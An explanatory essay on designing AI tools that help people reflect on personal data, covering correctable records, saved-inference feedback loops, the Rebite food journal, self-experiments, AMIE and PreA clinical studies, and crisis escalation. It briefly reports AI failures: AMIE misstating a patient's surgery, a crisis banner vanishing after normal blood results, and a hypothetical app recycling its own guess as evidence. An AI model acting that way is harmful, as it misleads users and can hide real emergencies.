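The user doesn't need to see all of this every evening. The message on the screen could be: "You slept about five hours on each of the last three nights and took 2,140 steps today. You wrote that you felt flat. These entries don't show why. Was anything different this week?" Tapping any part of the message would open the entry behind it.

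The app no longer brings up burnout. A user who thinks the word fits can raise it, and the app can then explain what it means and what a doctor would ask.

Where the sleep figures come from matters because the phone's software estimated sleep rather than measuring it directly. Such estimates can be badly wrong. The data that Zhu and colleagues used included a sleep estimate of more than 25 hours for one night. A user who knows that the figure depends partly on screen use can work out that an evening spent reading a paper book may have counted as sleep.

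Users also need a way to dispute each field, and the app's response should depend on the field. If someone reports that the phone spent Wednesday on a desk, the app should keep the count of 2,140 steps but mark it as unreliable. If they change "felt flat" to "felt ill", the app should accept the correction, since the user is the authority on how they felt. If they reject the inference, the app should stop using it in later answers.

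The software has to store which entries each inference depends on, so that if the user corrects their sleep figures, for example, it can find every inference that relied on them and either withdraw it or work it out again. Without those links, the old conclusions would remain after the figures were corrected.

### How a saved guess becomes evidence

Many AI assistants save notes so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Suppose the burnout app saves "User has burnout" on Wednesday. On Saturday, the user asks whether to accept a job with longer hours. The app retrieves the note and advises against the job "given your burnout". The user may take this as a second sign of burnout, although both messages are based on the same three nights and the same two words.

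The effect can grow each time the app reuses the note. Suppose 10% of people like the user have burnout, and a week like this one is twice as likely in someone who has it. The odds start at 1 to 9 and double to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%. If the app then counts its saved note as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. Another round makes them 8 to 9, or 47%. The probability has more than doubled since the first answer, even though the user has reported nothing new.

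A language model doesn't do this calculation, but an earlier guess in the prompt can still shift its next answer, as it did in the test on intensive-care patients.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, give a general limit on what an assistant can know about its user. They write it as:

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

*S* is the user's actual state, *H* is everything the system has observed about them, and *A* is the system's response. *I* stands for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The formula means that the response cannot contain more information about this user's state than the observations do. A saved summary comes from those observations, so it adds no information about the user, however often the system retrieves it.

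Summaries are still useful, because a model can process only so much text at once and a good summary helps it use a long history. But the note should read "On 5 March the model suggested that short sleep might be affecting the user's mood; unconfirmed", and the app should be able to retrieve the original entries along with it. An expiry date would also help, because a guess about one week in March is a poor basis for advice in June.

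A childhood rash recorded as a penicillin allergy can stay in a patient's medical records for decades, and doctors may avoid the drug without asking what the diagnosis was based on. Notes written by AI could spread such errors faster. In a clinic study of AMIE, Google's medical AI, the system told one patient that an operation was still to come when it had already taken place. A doctor watching the chat corrected the mistake, which the patient's own doctor might otherwise have read in the transcript and believed.

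### Conclusions, explanations and questions

Once the record is sound, an app can help someone reflect on it in several ways. Suppose the user wants to know why Wednesday went badly.

| Reply | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conclusion | "Poor sleep is lowering your mood." | It is quick to read and easy to act on | The user may stop looking for other causes |
| Several explanations | "A cold, trouble at work or the short nights could each lead to a day like this." | It may remind the user of something they had overlooked | The real cause may not be on the list |
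| A question | "What was different about Wednesday?" | The user can supply facts that no sensor recorded | It takes effort, and the user may not know |

The risk that users will defer to the app's account of their lives is greatest when the app offers a conclusion. Careful wording helps only a little, since "may be lowering your mood" still suggests a single cause.

A question can also lead the user towards a particular answer. Most people who are asked "Has work been stressful?" can find some stress at work if they look for it. An open question is safer, and it should usually come before any list of explanations so that the user doesn't just repeat the list. If the user can't think of anything, the app can offer some possibilities and name a fact that would help distinguish them, such as a raised temperature, which would suggest a cold.

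Even a good question can make users less careful. In the shopping experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions checked its recommendations less closely. After asking about Wednesday, the app should therefore show which facts from the user it has used and which it still lacks.

### One meal, two goals

Li and Epstein (2026), in *Supporting The Many Lives of Personal Data with Rebite*, tested a food journal that offers more than one interpretation of the same record. Users photograph their meals and choose a goal, such as losing weight. Rebite, which runs on GPT-4o, turns the goal into three main nutritional measures with targets, estimates what is on the plate and assesses the meal against the targets. When the user changes goals, it reassesses every stored meal. People in the study saw contrasts like these:

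| Meal | Under one goal | Under another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | Weight loss: good for protein | Blood fats and blood pressure: good for omega-3, but a concern for salt |
| Pasta after a bike ride | Recovery: helps restore the body's energy stores | Blood sugar control: may make blood sugar unstable |
| Protein shake | Muscle gain: supportive | Balanced eating: low in variety |

Each of these assessments depends on what the person wants, so no single one is correct. The cyclist who logged the pasta made a rule to eat carbohydrates on training days and limit them on other days. Another participant decided that long-term heart health mattered more to her than losing weight. The app had shown her that the two goals conflicted and left the decision to her.

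Li and Epstein argue that reinterpretation makes sense only if the recorded facts stay the same. Otherwise, users can't tell whether the app has changed its assessment of a meal or its description of it. Rebite helps by taking nutrient values from an official American food database where it can. But when a user changes goals, the model analyses each photo again with the new goal in its prompt, so its estimate of what was on the plate could also change. Storing a list of foods that the user has confirmed would be safer.

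The study followed 21 people who already had at least two dietary goals. It lasted a week, and participants changed goals after four days. On a five-point scale, they rated their awareness of their current goal at 4.71 with Rebite, compared with 4.00 for the food trackers they had used before. They also said they more often noticed patterns across meals and rethought what their goals meant. Scores for exploration and insight rose only slightly, and the increases could be due to chance.

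This is weak evidence that the app caused the difference, because people compared a new app with their memories of old ones and nobody used a different app for the same week. Li and Epstein also didn't measure whether anyone ate differently. The interviews are more informative, especially about what went wrong. One man, who had chosen his earlier meals for good reasons, said of the new assessments, "It felt like something I did before was being judged as wrong." Others wanted to start afresh without their old entries.

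An app would be less likely to judge past choices by current goals if it kept the original goal with each entry, for example "You chose this meal when you were trying to build muscle." It could also reassess past entries only when the user asks. The same applies to records of mood and money. A month of low savings looks like a failure against this year's goal, but the user may have paid for a funeral that month.

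Rebite's measures also left things out. A participant tracking recovery from exercise said it depended on mood, training and rest as well as food. An app can make a goal seem more exact by turning it into three numbers, even if those numbers miss much of what the person cares about.

### Testing an explanation over two weeks

Users can sometimes test an explanation instead of choosing the most plausible one. Suppose someone suspects that coffee after 3pm shortens their sleep. Comparing past days with and without late coffee wouldn't settle it, because they may drink late coffee more often on stressful days, when they would sleep badly anyway.

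A better method is to decide in advance which days will include coffee:

1. Choose one outcome, such as minutes of sleep, before starting.
2. Toss a coin for each day of the week. Heads means late coffee on that day in the first week and none in the second, and tails means the reverse.
3. Keep to the schedule, with the same amount of coffee at the same time.
4. After two weeks, compare each day with its partner.

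Every weekday then appears once with late coffee and once without, so a lie-in on Sundays can't distort the comparison. Here is an invented set of results, in minutes of sleep:

| Day | Late coffee | No late coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 380 | 425 | −45 |
| Tuesday | 400 | 420 | −20 |
| Wednesday | 365 | 430 | −65 |
| Thursday | 415 | 395 | +20 |
| Friday | 390 | 420 | −30 |
| Saturday | 375 | 415 | −40 |
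| Sunday | 405 | 435 | −30 |
| Average | 390 | 420 | −30 |

The user slept 30 minutes less on average after late coffee. If coffee made no difference, each night's sleep would have been the same whichever way the coin fell, and a different toss would only have swapped the plus or minus sign for that day. Seven tosses can fall in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Only three of them would give an average loss of 30 minutes or more: the actual result, the one in which Thursday's sign also becomes negative, and the one in which Thursday's becomes negative and Tuesday's positive. The probability of a loss at least this large by chance alone is therefore 3 in 128, or about 2%.

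That is reasonable evidence that late coffee shortens this user's sleep. But the user knew which days included coffee, and expecting a bad night can cause one. A partner could solve this problem by secretly switching between ordinary and decaffeinated coffee. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since a standard calculation gives a range of about 6 to 54 minutes. The result is an average over two weeks, so it doesn't show that coffee caused any particular bad night. It also doesn't rule out other problems, such as a breathing disorder that disturbs sleep every night.

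If the two averages had been almost equal, the user couldn't have concluded that coffee is harmless, because 14 nights are too few to detect a small effect. Testing many habits creates the opposite problem, which is false alarms. If someone tests ten harmless habits and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An app that searches dozens of habits for patterns will probably find some that are due to chance.

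This method suits changes that are easy to make and reverse, and whose effects appear and fade quickly. An app can set the schedule, send reminders and calculate the results. It should not suggest skipping a prescribed medicine on alternate days, or start a two-week test for a problem that needs a doctor's attention this week.

### Handing the record to a doctor

A tool can also prepare a record for someone with the authority to diagnose. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in this role at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients with urgent but non-emergency appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised its understanding and invited corrections. It then gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received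 a summary and the transcript.

A hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them also attended the appointment. A physician watched every chat on a video call and spoke to the patient afterwards. No physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but by the same calculation as for Utah's first 100 acne patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%.

Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed each patient's records to decide the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and first in 56%. Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

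*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's own account of the study, offers an explanation. AMIE could not examine the patients or see their medical records, while the doctors could do both and also knew how their clinic worked. This is a good reason to have the tool gather the history and leave the plan to the doctor. The study also left the plan to the doctors, since neither they nor the patients saw AMIE's treatment plans.

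*The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed version in October. Google announced it on 8 October in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Three reports describe its results: Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* and Yesil's *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (2026). The main findings match the preprint's, but the number of corrections is higher.

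| | Preprint | *Lancet* version, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stops | None | None |
| Chats that a supervisor corrected or added to | 3 | As many as 6 |
| Final diagnosis on AMIE's list | 90% | 90% |
| Final diagnosis in the first three | 75% | 75% |
| Doctors better on cost and practicality | Yes | Yes |

According to Hits Radio, the higher count consists of one hallucination and five chats in which someone added clinical information. The two versions may count different things. Either way, chats with "no safety stops" could still have needed help. A doctor also rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

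The 90% has a weakness in both versions because AMIE's list could have influenced the diagnosis used to score it. The clinic's doctors received the list before they saw the patient, and their notes later helped determine the final diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed that diagnosis. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions and the patient recovered, the suggestion would count as correct. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these untested cases, although they may just have been easier. The physicians who supervised the chats also warned about this kind of anchoring.

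Doctors generally found the summaries useful. In the 44 visits for which a doctor had read the material and completed a survey, AMIE helped with preparation in 33. In interviews, doctors said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them. But in the other 16 of the 60 surveyed visits, the doctor had not had a chance to read the material.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. The *Lancet* paper states that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", according to Hits Radio. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, said the study also cannot show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision.

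A randomised trial in China gives better evidence about time. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, describes the trial, which tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit. The researchers randomised 2,138 people and analysed results from 2,069. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients who used it found it easier to communicate with the doctor. They also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time rose by more than two minutes, although the doctor's fell by 1.27.

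These findings suggest that the handover should start with the patient's own words and the measurements, because a doctor with three minutes may read only the top of the first page. What is still unknown should come next. The model's list of possible diagnoses should be on a separate page, which the doctor can open after forming a first impression.

### A budget that leaves the choice open

The same separation works for money. Suppose a woman wants to save £3,000 for a course within a year, or £250 a month. Her budgeting app is connected to her bank account. Last month she earned £2,100 and had £50 left after paying £1,450 in rent and bills and spending another £600, including £210 on takeaways.

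An app that offers conclusions might display "You are overspending on takeaways." One that keeps the four fields apart would show the £210 spent on takeaways and the question "Was anything about this unusual?" The user replies that £120 of it paid for her flatmates' food and that they repaid her in cash. The bank data couldn't show this. Her own takeaways cost £90, and she really had £170 left.

She is therefore £80 short of her monthly target. The app can calculate two ways to close the gap:

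- If she spends £80 less each month, she will have the £3,000 in a year.
- If she changes nothing, she will have it in about 18 months (£3,000 divided by £170 is 17.6).

The app should state that both figures assume last month was typical. It can't work out whether eating with her flatmates is worth a six-month delay, because that depends on how much she values the evenings and how soon she needs the course. If the figures had shown missed rent or growing debt, the app should have suggested a debt adviser instead of another way to sort her spending.

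### When to stop reflecting

Some problems are too urgent to leave time for reflection. The physicians who watched AMIE's chats could stop one for any of four reasons: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. The clinic had also screened out emergencies and excluded mental health problems. Even so, two patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, one a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern related to mental health, both of which the study excluded.

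A diary app has no clinic staff to screen its users and no physician to monitor them. Someone may open it to record their sleep and write that they don't want to wake up, so the developer has to decide in advance which entries will make the app interrupt its usual questions.

| What the user reports | What the app should tell them to do |
|---|---|
| Chest pain, trouble breathing, sudden weakness on one side or a sudden, severe headache | Call an ambulance now |
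| Thoughts of suicide or of harming someone | Call a crisis line, or the emergency number if the danger is immediate |
| Violence or threats from a partner | Call the emergency number if in danger now, or a domestic abuse helpline when it is safe |
| A caller who is urging them to move their savings | Hang up and ring the bank on the number printed on their card |

In these cases the instruction should come first, in plain words and with the right phone number for the user's country. An open question such as "What do you think is behind this feeling?" would waste time. The tool should ask only questions whose answers change what to do next, such as whether the person is alone.

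Reassuring data should never cancel the warning. In one scenario in the Mount Sinai test, normal blood results made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear. A normal heart rate on a watch is no evidence that someone is safe from suicide, and it doesn't rule out a stroke.

If a sensor reading is alarming but the person has not reported any symptoms, the app should ask how they feel and suggest that they check their pulse, because a loose watch strap can produce a falsely high heart rate reading. If they feel faint or have chest pain, the app should tell them to get help, whatever the watch shows.

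Some problems become serious without any single alarming entry. If someone has written "felt flat" every day for two weeks, the app should suggest a doctor's appointment and offer to prepare the record for it, rather than ask about it again.

Developers should accept many false alarms because the action threshold is low. An unnecessary message wastes a few seconds, while a missed emergency can be fatal, so even a small probability of an emergency justifies the message. But if an app displays a crisis line whenever someone writes "I'm dying of embarrassment", users will learn to ignore it.

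### What careful tools cost

All of this takes more effort from users than reading a one-line verdict. They have to answer questions, correct entries and perhaps follow a coffee schedule for two weeks. Four of the 25 people Li and Epstein recruited dropped out within the week, citing usability problems and lack of time, even though those who finished received an $80 gift card, an incentive that typical users of such an app won't have.

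Some of the effort of recording may be worthwhile in itself. Talebirad and colleagues cite a review of 138 randomised studies, which found that encouraging people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals, and helped more when they recorded or reported the results. An app that collects everything automatically could lose part of that benefit, although the review covered monitoring in general, not AI tools.

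People also stop using a tool when its answers are too vague. Li and Epstein describe earlier research in which people who asked generative AI about their health data had to keep rewriting their questions to get relevant answers, and gave up when the answers stayed generic. "Many things can affect sleep" is true but of little use to someone who has recorded a month of sleep data. A careful answer can still be specific: "Your five shortest nights all followed days when you worked past 8pm. That could be chance, and you could test it."

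Users must share more to get specific answers, but they may hesitate to do so until the app has proved useful. In a study of a chatbot that used personal context, also cited by Talebirad and colleagues, those who described their circumstances more often received more relevant suggestions. Inaccurate suggestions and privacy worries put others off. Some were also reluctant to criticise the chatbot, so a button marked "This is wrong" may collect more corrections than an invitation to discuss the error.

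Talebirad and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate rating of an answer from their later judgment of whether it helped. A confident explanation may get a better rating at first, while the benefit of a good question may appear only weeks later. A developer who measured only immediate ratings would probably remove the questions. Asking users after a month which suggestions had proved right and which they regretted following would give a fairer comparison.

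The app can also limit the user's work by automatically filling in measurements and where they came from, and by asking a question only when the answer would change its reply. On most evenings it would have no questions. A user who wants only the step count should be able to switch off the questions and explanations, but not any instruction to call an ambulance.
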